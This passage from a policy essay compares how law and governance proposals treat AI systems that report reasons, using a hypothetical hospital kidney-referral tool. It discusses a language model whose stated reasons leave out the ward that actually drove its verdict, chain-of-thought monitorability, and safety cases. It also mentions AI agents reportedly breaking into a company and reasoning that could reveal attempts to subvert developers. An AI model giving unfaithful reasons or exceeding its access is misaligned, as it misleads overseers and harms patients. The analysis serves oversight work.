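Treating AI like people would not mean treating the two products alike either. London's examples show that doctors prescribe drugs without knowing how they work, but a doctor can still say why she prescribed one to a particular patient. If she refused someone an appointment and said only that she is usually right, few people would accept that. By that standard, the score tool falls short because it gives no reason for its decision, whereas the language model at least appears to give one. An article on Verfassungsblog favours keeping the existing human standard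 for official decisions made with AI, so that the agency remains responsible and has to answer questions in ordinary language. Under that approach, the hospital would owe the patient an explanation whichever product it used.

The comparison is also no reason to skip checks on the language model's paragraphs. If the hospital discovered that the ward was affecting the model's verdicts, it would be strange to ignore this because some doctors might have the same bias. Checking the doctors' referrals by ward as well would make more sense.

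## What existing laws and rules require

Existing law has no separate category for AI systems that report reasons. Depending on how a system is used, giving reasons can bring a legal advantage, be required, or matter little. Under American medical-device law, a language model's written reasons might exempt the product from regulation. An American lender has to give reasons for refusing credit even if its system supplies none, and European law gives people similar rights over many automated decisions. American courts mainly ask whether machine output is reliable, although judges have struggled to write that test into a rule.

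### Medical software in the United States

Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients normally counts as a medical device in the United States, which brings it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2016 Congress removed some of this software from the definition of a device, through what is now section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's guidance on which products qualify, and it replaced a stricter version from 2022. As the law firm Covington sets out, software has to meet four criteria:

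1. Its purpose is not to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from equipment that collects them.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. Its purpose is to support health professionals, or give them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient.

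A program that marks X-rays as suspicious fails the first criterion, however good the reasons it gives. The hospital's two products probably pass, because they use test results already in the patient's record.

The second criterion is now easier to meet. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, another law firm's analysis, explains that the FDA used to count only information that doctors and patients would commonly discuss. The agency now also counts relevant information supported by "well-understood and accepted sources". Creatinine clearly qualifies, but a patient's insurer seems less likely to, so a language model that reads the whole record may use information that the exemption does not cover.

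The third criterion limits the exemption to software for professionals, so a chatbot that advises patients directly does not qualify. In 2022 the FDA also read "recommendations" to mean that software had to offer a list of options. Developers complained that sometimes only one option made medical sense. The 2026 guidance lets software give a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, but it does not explain how developers should decide when that is the case. Covington points out that the FDA has only said it will not enforce the law against these products and has not changed its reading of the statute, so a later administration could reverse the policy without going to Congress.

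The FDA has also become more accepting of risk scores. Cooley reports that the agency does not intend to regulate some software that calculates a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event from test results and lifestyle. A score for the risk of kidney failure seems similar. But software that predicts a patient's response to treatment is still a device, so the hospital could lose the exemption if it used a similar score to predict who would benefit from dialysis.

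The fourth criterion separates the hospital's two products. The score tool gives the doctor a number but no basis for it that she can review, so it is probably a device. The points sheet easily meets the criterion, because the doctor can add up the points herself. The language model at least appears to meet it, because it gives her a paragraph of reasons.

Reasons don't help a doctor who has no time to read them. The FDA's guidance treats software for time-critical decisions as a device, and Cooley gives the example of recommendations that need a response within 24 hours. A sepsis alert would therefore stay regulated even if it came with an excellent explanation. The FDA used to discuss urgency and automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever an automated system suggests, under the third criterion, and now discusses them under the fourth. That seems the right place, since both affect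 whether a doctor can really review the reasons.

Cooley objects that the FDA's only source on automation bias is a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. The citation is weak, but newer evidence supports the agency's concern, including the experiment in which clinicians did worse with a biased model even when they saw heatmaps.

### Could an unfaithful reason satisfy the FDA's test?

Suppose the language model flags a patient because of the ward that ordered her blood test, but its paragraph instead cites a rise in her creatinine from 90 to 150 and a clinical guideline that recommends referral. The doctor can check the blood tests and look up the guideline, so she can review the "basis" for the recommendation if that word means the medical case for it. If it means whatever led the model to its recommendation, she can't, because the paragraph doesn't mention the ward.

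The guidance fits the second meaning better. According to Covington, the FDA repeatedly stresses that recommendations should rest on sources such as guidelines and peer-reviewed research, so it is asking for good medical reasons. The second meaning also fits the statute's stated aim, which is that the doctor should not rely primarily on the software. If the rise in creatinine and the guideline would be enough to persuade her to refer the patient, she isn't relying on the software, and how the model reached its answer matters less for this patient. So a plausible but unfaithful reason could probably satisfy the test if it is strong enough to justify the decision by itself.

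Many reasons are not that strong. If the doctor reads in the paragraph that the patient is 61, that her creatinine has risen from 90 to 98, and that her risk is therefore high, the doctor can confirm the first two claims but has to trust the model on the third. The doctor would then be relying primarily on the model, even if the paragraph were perfectly faithful.

The criterion also concerns what the software is intended to do, so a seller that gives doctors everything they need to review the reasons can meet it even if busy doctors accept the software's conclusions without checking them.

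The test may also favour software that gives plausible reasons over software that discloses its actual basis. A score tool might give a patient a high score because the patient resembles thousands of earlier patients who developed kidney failure, but that pattern is not an established medical source. A language model can cite a guideline whether or not the guideline affected its output, and so look more like exempt software than the score tool does. Covington notes that the FDA's guidance does not address proprietary algorithms, new kinds of data or AI, although the agency announced it as focused on AI.

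Cooley lists software that lacks verification and validation among the FDA's examples of regulated devices, so a seller cannot rely on convincing prose alone. But if the seller concludes that its product is exempt, the FDA will not normally examine the tests before doctors start using the product.

### Refusing credit in the United States

An American lender that refuses credit has to explain why, whatever kind of system it used. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require the lender to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender must identify the principal reasons and cannot just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or refer to its internal standards.

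The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons for refusing credit to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose a reason it relied on even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. A reason that could justify the refusal but played no part in it therefore does not meet the requirement.

But it is not always obvious which factor was the main reason. The commentary accepts more than one method for choosing reasons from a points-based credit score. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just qualified, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 60 when the pass mark is 75:

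| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 28 |
| Existing debts | 30 | 35 | 36 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 12 | 25 |

The applicant is furthest behind on income (10 points) when compared with people who barely passed, and on credit history (15 points) when compared with all applicants. The lender could accurately give either as the first reason. She might look for a better-paid job if the lender names income, or wait a few years if it names credit history.

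This is harder with a neural network, which does not assign separate points to each factor. The lender could use a method such as SHAP to divide the score among the factors, but would then have to show that the result described the factors the network had used. A lender using a language model might copy the model's explanation into the letter. If the explanation gave the applicant's income as the reason but the refusal depended on her postcode, the letter would be inaccurate even if her income would have justified a refusal.

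In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing an applicant even if their algorithm is too complex to understand. In a second circular in 2023, it warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from the bureau's sample form if that reason did not accurately describe why they had refused the applicant.

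Mondaq's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance On Immigrant Fair Lending* reports that in May 2025 the bureau withdrew a number of guidance documents, many of which interpreted the Act or Regulation B. The two circulars may therefore no longer be the bureau's current policy. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so withdrawing a circular does not remove it, though it may make enforcement less likely.

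The bureau also changed Regulation B in April 2026. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists three main changes. None concerns the reasons for a refusal, but one ends liability under Regulation B for disparate impact, which is when a neutral-looking rule has worse effects on one group. The bureau now says the Act covers a neutral criterion only if somebody designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

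Suppose a lender's network refuses 30 per cent of women and 15 per cent of men because it has learned to give lower scores to people with gaps in their employment. Krishnan recommends comparing outcomes, which would reveal the difference, but under the new rule the difference alone does not break the regulation. The network has no intentions, and the lender may not have known what the network had learned. A rejected applicant given a faithful reason would learn that the gap in her employment counted against her. That might help her apply elsewhere, but it would not prove that anyone meant to disadvantage women.

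These changes took effect on 21 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *Interagency Special Purpose Credit Program Statement Rescinded*, but a court could overturn them. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the bureau on 29 October, asking a federal court in Massachusetts to reject all three changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

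### Explaining automated decisions in the European Union

European law also requires organisations to explain certain decisions, even when their systems give no reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain decisions that a computer makes about them without real human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a person or organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision.

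The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the GDPR right to information about automated decisions on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that result.

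The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claimed the information was a trade secret, it would have to show the information to a court or data protection authority, which would decide how much she could see.

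The score tool could meet this standard fairly well without producing reasons. The hospital could rerun it on altered records and tell a patient that she would have got a specialist appointment if her creatinine had been 150 instead of 110. That statement would be true even if nobody understood how the tool worked. The language model's paragraph might not be enough, because it could describe principles the model had not applied, so the hospital would do better to rerun the language model on altered records too.

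The GDPR right to an explanation is less certain to apply if a doctor makes the final decision. But the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. A hospital might therefore still have to explain its scores even if a doctor approves every one.

Article 86 applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, even if the decision was not fully automated. She can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the main elements of the decision itself. Because the explanation has to cover more than the system's output, the article comes close to the view that standards should apply to the decision.

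The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, hiring and assessing eligibility for public services such as healthcare. A system that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device is not on that list. A patient might therefore have this right when a public hospital uses a scoring tool to ration appointments, but not when a doctor uses the same tool to help with a diagnosis.

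When the Article 86 right begins is not entirely clear. The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start mainly in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. The later date is for AI in products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a separate chapter on enforcement and remedies, so a patient could argue that it has applied since August 2026. The hospital could reply that a right concerning high-risk systems makes little sense before the rules for those systems apply. The GDPR right does not depend on the new dates.

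### Machine output in American courts

When an expert witness relies on an AI tool, American federal courts already ask whether the tool is reliable. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. A memorandum to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, describes two experts who failed this kind of scrutiny. One used software to estimate the importance of patents but could not explain how the software calculated its scores. The other, in a New York state court, checked his figures with Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot, but could not remember what he had asked it. When the court asked Copilot one question several times, it got a different figure each time.

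The law is less clear when no expert testifies. In a 2025 case described in the memorandum, a woman who suspected that someone was stealing her mail sent herself an envelope with an Apple AirTag inside. The tracker led to the defendant's home. She did not know how the device worked, but she had already tried it in a parcel to her brother. The appeals court accepted this as enough evidence that the device was reliable. AirTags probably are reliable, but a device that works only one time in 20 could also pass a single trial. A witness who knows nothing about a machine may therefore face fewer questions about it than an expert would.

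The Advisory Committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. According to the published text in National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), the rule would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert and that evidence would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The court could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* says the rule would not cover simple instruments such as thermometers. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Department of Justice opposed.

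Critics disagreed about whether the rule went too far or not far enough. The American Association for Justice feared that it would make courts re-examine the reliability of familiar evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others complained that it would not help with deepfakes, because it applied only when a party admitted that a machine had produced the evidence. Some worried that poorer litigants could not afford the experts needed to examine a complex system. One critic objected in testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) that Rule 702 was written for human experts and that courts should not have to adapt it for machines.

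The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argued that the rule would let in more unreliable evidence. A party might take it as permission to present a machine's opinion without an expert the other side could question. The objection is serious because even if the opinion passed a reliability hearing, the other side would still have no one to cross-examine in front of the jury.

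The committee revised the draft in response. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) explains that the new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated and requires a party to give its opponent advance notice. It also normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though the court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

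The draft note to judges says a court should usually find that a system nobody can explain has not been shown to be reliable. The party offering the evidence can overcome this presumption by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by producing, for example, validation studies with a low error rate. This is close to Durán's computational reliabilism, except that the note starts from a presumption against the unexplained system.

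Suppose a patient sues the hospital after losing her kidneys, and her lawyer offers as evidence the language model's conclusion that a doctor missed the signs. The model's reasons might help the jury understand the claim, but they would not show that the model was reliable. The 100-patient test would help more, though the judge would still have to decide whether ten errors in 100 is a low rate, since the draft sets no limit. Under the note, judges should also consider whether the tests resembled the case before them. If the patient had a rare disease, a good average result for common kidney problems might not be enough.

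Some legal scholars would require an explanation to be faithful, which the draft does not. Feigenson and Carney, in an article quoted in the committee's memorandum, argue that an explanation of AI evidence should reasonably represent what the system did, be understandable, and give enough detail to justify the output. They doubt that any expert could fully explain how generative AI reached a finding. Courts will exclude the evidence if they insist on a detailed account of the mechanism, but may admit it if they accept good tests instead.

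On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the revised rule for another round of comments. It wanted technology experts to examine the draft first and advise on whether courts needed the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years.

The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), they struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary software use. The law firm's account does not report a vote. By 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 is therefore still a proposal, and courts must use the existing rules.

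Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would instead extend the hearsay rule, with its exceptions, to statements by AI. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the summary of his article, which points out that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would usually keep it out.

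His proposal suits language models better than score tools, because a language model's output looks much more like something a witness might say. The committee had thought hearsay law was a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. A lawyer could ask a language model follow-up questions, but its answers might be no more faithful than its original reasons.

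### How the four regimes treat reasons

The table compares what each regime would require of a product like the score tool and one like the language model. The credit example is a hypothetical lender that uses similar products to assess applicants.

| Regime | System without reasons | System with reasons | Must the reasons be the actual ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical software | Usually regulated as a device | May be exempt if it meets all four criteria | Unclear, and probably not always |
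| US credit | Lender must find and give specific reasons | Lender must check that the reasons are accurate | Yes |
| European Union | Organisation must explain decisions the law covers | Same duty | Yes under the GDPR, less explicit in Article 86 |
| US courts under draft Rule 707 | Must be shown to be reliable, normally by an expert | Same requirement | The draft does not say |

Only the medical exemption gives a system an advantage for reporting reasons. It is based on the assumption that a doctor who can check the reasons will catch mistakes, so the government has less need to check the product. That assumption is reasonable for the points sheet but riskier for the language model, because the exemption does not require evidence that doctors accept fewer wrong verdicts after reading the model's paragraphs.

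The credit and European rules have a different purpose, which is to protect the person affected. She may want to correct a mistake or improve her chances next time, and unfaithful reasons would mislead her about both, so it makes sense that these rules are stricter about accuracy than the medical exemption. But an applicant who receives a sensible but false reason has little cause to complain, so a regulator would have to test the system to discover the error.

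Draft Rule 707 puts reliability first and the medical exemption does not, which could cause trouble for a hospital that deals with both. A seller might add a paragraph of reasons to its product, conclude that the product was exempt, and never do the large study that the FDA might have wanted. If a patient later sued and the hospital wanted to use the model's output in its defence, a judge applying the draft rule would ask for much the same study, and the paragraph of reasons would do little to get the output admitted.

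## Standards proposed for each kind of system, applied to one case

If the FDA doesn't review a product, the hospital still has to decide what evidence to ask for before doctors use it. The proposals for score tools mostly concern testing. The most detailed proposals for systems that report reasons come from people worried about AI agents, which act on their own as well as answering questions, so the hospital has to adapt those proposals.

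### Standards for reliable predictors

Together, the proposals for predictors would require someone to test the tool on the kind of patients it will serve, report its accuracy for each patient group, keep checking it in use, and name a person who answers for its errors. Theunissen and Browning want doctors to know which patients a tool suits and when its next test is due. Krishnan's method for finding discrimination needs results for each group. Smart and colleagues ask for continual checks and for someone to be accountable.

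Durán uses the example of a microscope to explain why evidence of this kind can be enough. People trust a microscope, even though it gives no reasons for its images, because its makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, its users have the background knowledge to observe effectively, and other scientists can accept or reject what those users report. But Durán sets no pass marks, so the hospital would have to choose its own.

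The hospital could start by running the score tool for six months without showing anyone the scores. At 200 patients a month, that gives 1,200 cases from its own wards. If the tool is right in 92 per cent of them, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 90 to 93.5 per cent, much narrower than the interval from 100 patients. Hiding the scores also keeps them from influencing treatment and distorting the results. The hospital should list the patient groups it will report on before it sees any results, and say when a group is too small to judge.

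It should also decide in advance what would make it suspend the tool. Suppose it does so whenever the month's errors, normally about 16, reach 25. It will suspend the tool needlessly about one month in 50, but if the error rate doubles, the first month's results will trigger a suspension about 93 per cent of the time. (It has to wait for the patients' outcomes before it can count the errors.)

The person responsible for errors needs the power to switch the tool off. If the contract makes only the seller responsible, and the seller blames the hospital's data, a patient still has nobody to ask about an error.

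All of this applies to the language model's verdicts as well.

### Licensing statements for claims about reasoning

Suppose the language model's seller says that the model's paragraphs let doctors "see how the AI thinks". Li and colleagues would require any such claim to come with a "licensing statement", which is not a legal license but an account of which conclusions the evidence supports. The statement names the property claimed, such as faithfulness or monitorability, and the material examined. It also records whether tests support each link in the argument, from the model's computation to the judgment of the person or program reading its output.

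It matters which material researchers test, because people may read something different. Li and colleagues distinguish the model's internal activations, its raw chain of thought, a summary or filtered version of that chain, and the explanation on the user's screen. A supplier's summary may omit expressions of doubt and changes of approach, making the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The hospital's doctors see only the explanation on the screen, so the seller can't rely only on tests of the raw chain of thought.

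Each link is supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if tests support every link it needs, and not licensed if any of those links is unsupported. If at least one is assumed and none is unsupported, the conclusion is conditionally licensed, and the statement should include a way to test the assumption. Li and colleagues license the use of their monitor to flag answers swayed by the professor's supposed opinion. They only conditionally license the claim that the model's answers depend on its written reasoning, because they had not edited the reasoning to see whether the answers changed.

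The hospital could fill in a statement for its language model from the invented results used earlier:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's computation to the paragraph | The paragraph left out the nurse's opinion in 36 of the 60 cases where the model withdrew its alert after reading it | Unsupported |
| From the written reasoning to the verdict | Nobody has edited the reasoning to see whether the verdict changes | Assumed |
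| From the paragraph and verdict to the doctor's judgment | Doctors corrected five of the model's ten errors but wrongly overruled two correct verdicts | Unsupported |

The doctors made more corrections (five) than new mistakes (two), but the difference could easily be luck (p = 0.45). If the proportions stayed the same in a test on 1,000 patients, there would be 50 corrections and 20 new mistakes, which would be strong evidence that doctors improve on the model. To find out whether the paragraphs caused the improvement, the hospital would also need a group of doctors who saw only the verdicts. Li and colleagues' test of their monitor also lacks such a comparison, although they mark its link as supported.

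Their standard can treat a seller that tests its system worse than one that doesn't. If a seller tests whether its paragraphs are faithful and the result is inconclusive, the link is unsupported and the seller's claim is not licensed. A rival that never ran the test can mark the link as assumed and get a conditional licence. Requiring the rival to say how someone could test the link helps a little, but a hospital should probably treat an untested link no better than one that a test has failed to support.

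Li and colleagues also point out that stronger monitors will need different evidence, because once a monitor may be better than human experts, its agreement with them no longer shows that it is right. In computer security, someone could run the attack the model described and see whether it works. The hospital would have to check verdicts against patients' outcomes, which it should be doing anyway.

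### Publishing how well a model can be monitored

The hospital did not build the model, so it can fill in only part of a licensing statement by itself. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asks developers to supply more of the evidence. It recommends that they create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models), and consider those results when deciding whether to train or release a model.

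They suggest several things to measure:

- whether another model finds the reasoning clear and coherent
- how much the model can work out without writing anything down
- whether changing the written reasoning changes the answer
- how often a monitor that reads the reasoning catches misbehaviour in a test environment

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an easy way to estimate two aspects of monitorability, by giving a standard prompt to any capable language model. These are legibility, or whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, or whether the text contains the reasoning someone would need to reach the same answer. Both are useful, but a well-written argument could score highly on both even if it played no part in how the system reached its verdict. A seller that published only these two scores would therefore not have shown that its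 paragraphs are faithful.

Korbak and colleagues don't propose a minimum monitorability score, and they say it is unclear how much would be enough in a given field. Developers would weigh monitorability against other considerations. If it fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model, or might accept a small fall in exchange for a large improvement in the model's behavior. A developer that chose a design without readable reasoning would record that choice in the system card.

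They also decline to recommend that developers show users the chain of thought. To avoid legal trouble and embarrassment, developers might then train the reasoning to look safe, which would make it less informative. The seller of the kidney model has the same temptation, since doctors and perhaps lawyers will read the paragraphs the model writes. The hospital might therefore learn more if the seller kept the raw reasoning for auditors and did not train the model on how that reasoning looked.

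### Safety cases

A developer could publish excellent monitorability scores for a dangerous model, so some people want developers to make an argument about the whole system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people.

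In September 2026, two months after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed moving this argument to an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains one of the most capable models by rewarding it for success. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

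Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, says that under the proposal a colleague who did not write the safety case would write a dissenting report on its weaknesses, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The leaders in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident. Auditors would get enough access to check the claims, and OpenAI would publish what it learned from serious incidents.

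These guidelines cover only training, not the use of a finished model, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI has since described checks at later stages too. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says it has introduced safety cases and evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also goes further than Korbak and colleagues. It argues that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before building models beyond agreed levels of capability, and that the criteria for passing the first level should focus on monitorability. OpenAI has not said how high a model would have to score. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for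 similar agreements a week earlier.

A company that writes, reviews and approves its own safety case may be too easily satisfied. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, and one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says they will get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including some of the evidence.

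A safety case does not depend on a system giving reasons, so the hospital could ask for one for either product. The dissenting report would be especially easy to copy, since the hospital could pay a kidney specialist who had no part in the purchase to write the best case against it. The specialist might ask how either product performs on each ward and, for the language model, what evidence shows that its paragraphs are faithful.

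### The four positions applied to the hospital's products

Suppose the hospital uses one of the products to help decide who sees a kidney specialist. The table illustrates what each position would then require. The writers who hold these positions have not considered these two products, and they disagree with one another on some details.

| Part of oversight | Tested reliability is enough | Stricter limits on systems without reasons | Additional checks on reported reasons | Standards attach to the decision |
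|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Same test and pass mark for both, with doctors taking part | The score tool must clearly beat the points sheet, and so must the language model unless its reasons are faithful | Same accuracy test for both, plus tests of whether the language model's reasons are faithful and how doctors use them | Same test for both, and a harder one than if the result only led to a blood test |
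| Monitoring | Compare verdicts with outcomes for each group of patients | Also check that the hospital's published account of how it ranks patients is still accurate | Also repeat the tests of the reasons when the seller changes the model | Also follow the patients who were refused, whichever product was used |
| Review | Let doctors overrule a verdict where this improves results | Refuse nobody on an unexplained verdict alone | Let doctors rely on the reasons only in ways that tests support | A doctor gives her own reasons for each refusal |
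| Answering for harm | Whoever vouched for the product's reliability | An official who can explain the ranking and why the hospital chose the product | The same person as for reliability, plus whoever presented the reasons as faithful | The hospital, for the decision to refuse |

All four positions would require the hospital to test either product on its own patients and compare verdicts with outcomes. The language model's paragraphs would not replace that accuracy test under any of them. A hospital unsure which position is right can therefore start with the four requirements for predictors.

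The positions differ most over whether doctors should be able to overrule the score tool. If it makes fewer mistakes when they can't, someone who cares only about tested reliability has no reason to let them. People who favour stricter limits would still object to refusing a patient on a score given without reasons. People who base standards on the kind of decision would object whether or not the system had given a written explanation. The hospital can't satisfy everyone, because giving doctors the final say may mean more missed patients.

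The positions also differ on how to spend money. On the third view, testing the paragraphs for faithfulness is essential. On the first, it is worth paying for only if it helps to find errors or improves doctors' decisions. People who hold the fourth view might prefer to spend the money on having doctors examine more of the patients with low scores.

### A missed patient

These differences matter after something goes wrong, as in the invented case of Ruth, a patient on the orthopaedic ward waiting for a new hip. Her creatinine has risen from 90 to 121 over three tests, and she has just started a painkiller that can damage the kidneys. The hospital's system rates her risk as low, a doctor accepts the result, and Ruth does not get an appointment with a kidney specialist. Four months later her kidneys fail.

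Suppose both products have the same fault. Each treats a blood test ordered on the orthopaedic ward as a sign of low risk, because most patients there have routine tests before an operation and have healthy kidneys.

If the hospital used the score tool, an investigator can first check that the tool had Ruth's correct data, then change the ward in her record and run it again. Suppose the score rises from 12 to 61, and an appointment required a score of 50. Changing the ward alone would have gotten Ruth an appointment, although other changes to her record might have done so too.

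A tool that is right 92 per cent of the time will miss some people, so one missed patient does not show that anyone was at fault. The investigator therefore looks at the other orthopaedic patients. She finds 11 who developed kidney failure that year, and the tool missed eight of them. On other wards it missed one in five. If its true miss rate were the same on the orthopaedic ward, the chance of missing eight or more out of 11 would be about 1 in 4,000.

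Who should answer for this depends on what people knew. If the seller tested the tool only on general medical wards and did not say so, much of the fault is the seller's. If the seller did say so, the official who approved the tool should have tested it on orthopaedic patients first. The doctor has less to answer for, because the hospital had told her that the tool was usually right and she could not have known that this ward was an exception. But she had the blood tests in front of her and could have asked why the score was so low.

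Suppose the hospital used the language model instead, and its paragraph gave dehydration before surgery as the probable cause of the rise in Ruth's creatinine. This was reasonable to consider, because a nurse had noted that Ruth was drinking very little. The investigator has more to read than with the score tool, but the paragraph directs her attention towards dehydration and away from the ward. If she believes it, she may conclude that Ruth was simply a difficult case.

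To check the paragraph, the investigator can rerun the model on altered records, several times each because its answers vary. Suppose it rates Ruth as low risk in 18 of 20 runs on the original record, and in 17 of 20 with the nurse's note deleted. When the investigator restores the note and changes the ward, the model rates Ruth as low risk in only four of 20. The ward had a large effect on the verdict, and the note about dehydration had little or none. The paragraph therefore left out an important cause and gave a false one. But the investigator can establish this only if the supplier still has the version of the model that assessed Ruth. Otherwise she would be testing a different model.

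The false reason may have contributed to the harm. The doctor might say that she would have ordered another blood test if the screen had shown only "low risk", but that dehydration seemed to explain the rise. Her memory of this may be wrong, so the hospital could test it by showing similar old records to other doctors, with and without the paragraph. If 30 out of 40 accept the low rating with the paragraph and only 12 out of 40 without it, the paragraph probably influenced her. Such reasons may also have harmed other patients, because staff who looked into earlier missed cases would have found a plausible medical reason in each one and no mention of the ward.

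Someone is also responsible for presenting the paragraph as an explanation. The seller is at fault if it did so without testing whether the paragraph was faithful. But if the seller's licensing statement marked the paragraph's faithfulness as unsupported, and the hospital still displayed it under the heading "Why this patient is at low risk", the hospital is at fault. The paragraph gave the doctor less reason for suspicion than a bare score would have, which counts in her favor, but it also gave her a claim she could have checked by repeating the blood test once Ruth had drunk enough water.

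If the doctor never read the paragraph, it did not contribute to Ruth's injury. Someone who cares only about tested reliability would say that the false reason added nothing to the fault. People who want additional checks would say that giving a false reason was still wrong, just as it is wrong for a pharmacist to mislabel a bottle even if nobody reads the label. Those who attach standards to the decision would be more concerned that the hospital refused Ruth an appointment without a doctor's own written reasons, which they would consider just as wrong if it had used the score tool.

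A faithful explanation might have prevented the harm. If the doctor had read that the model rated Ruth as low risk largely because her blood test came from the orthopaedic ward, they could have seen that this was a poor reason to ignore rising creatinine.
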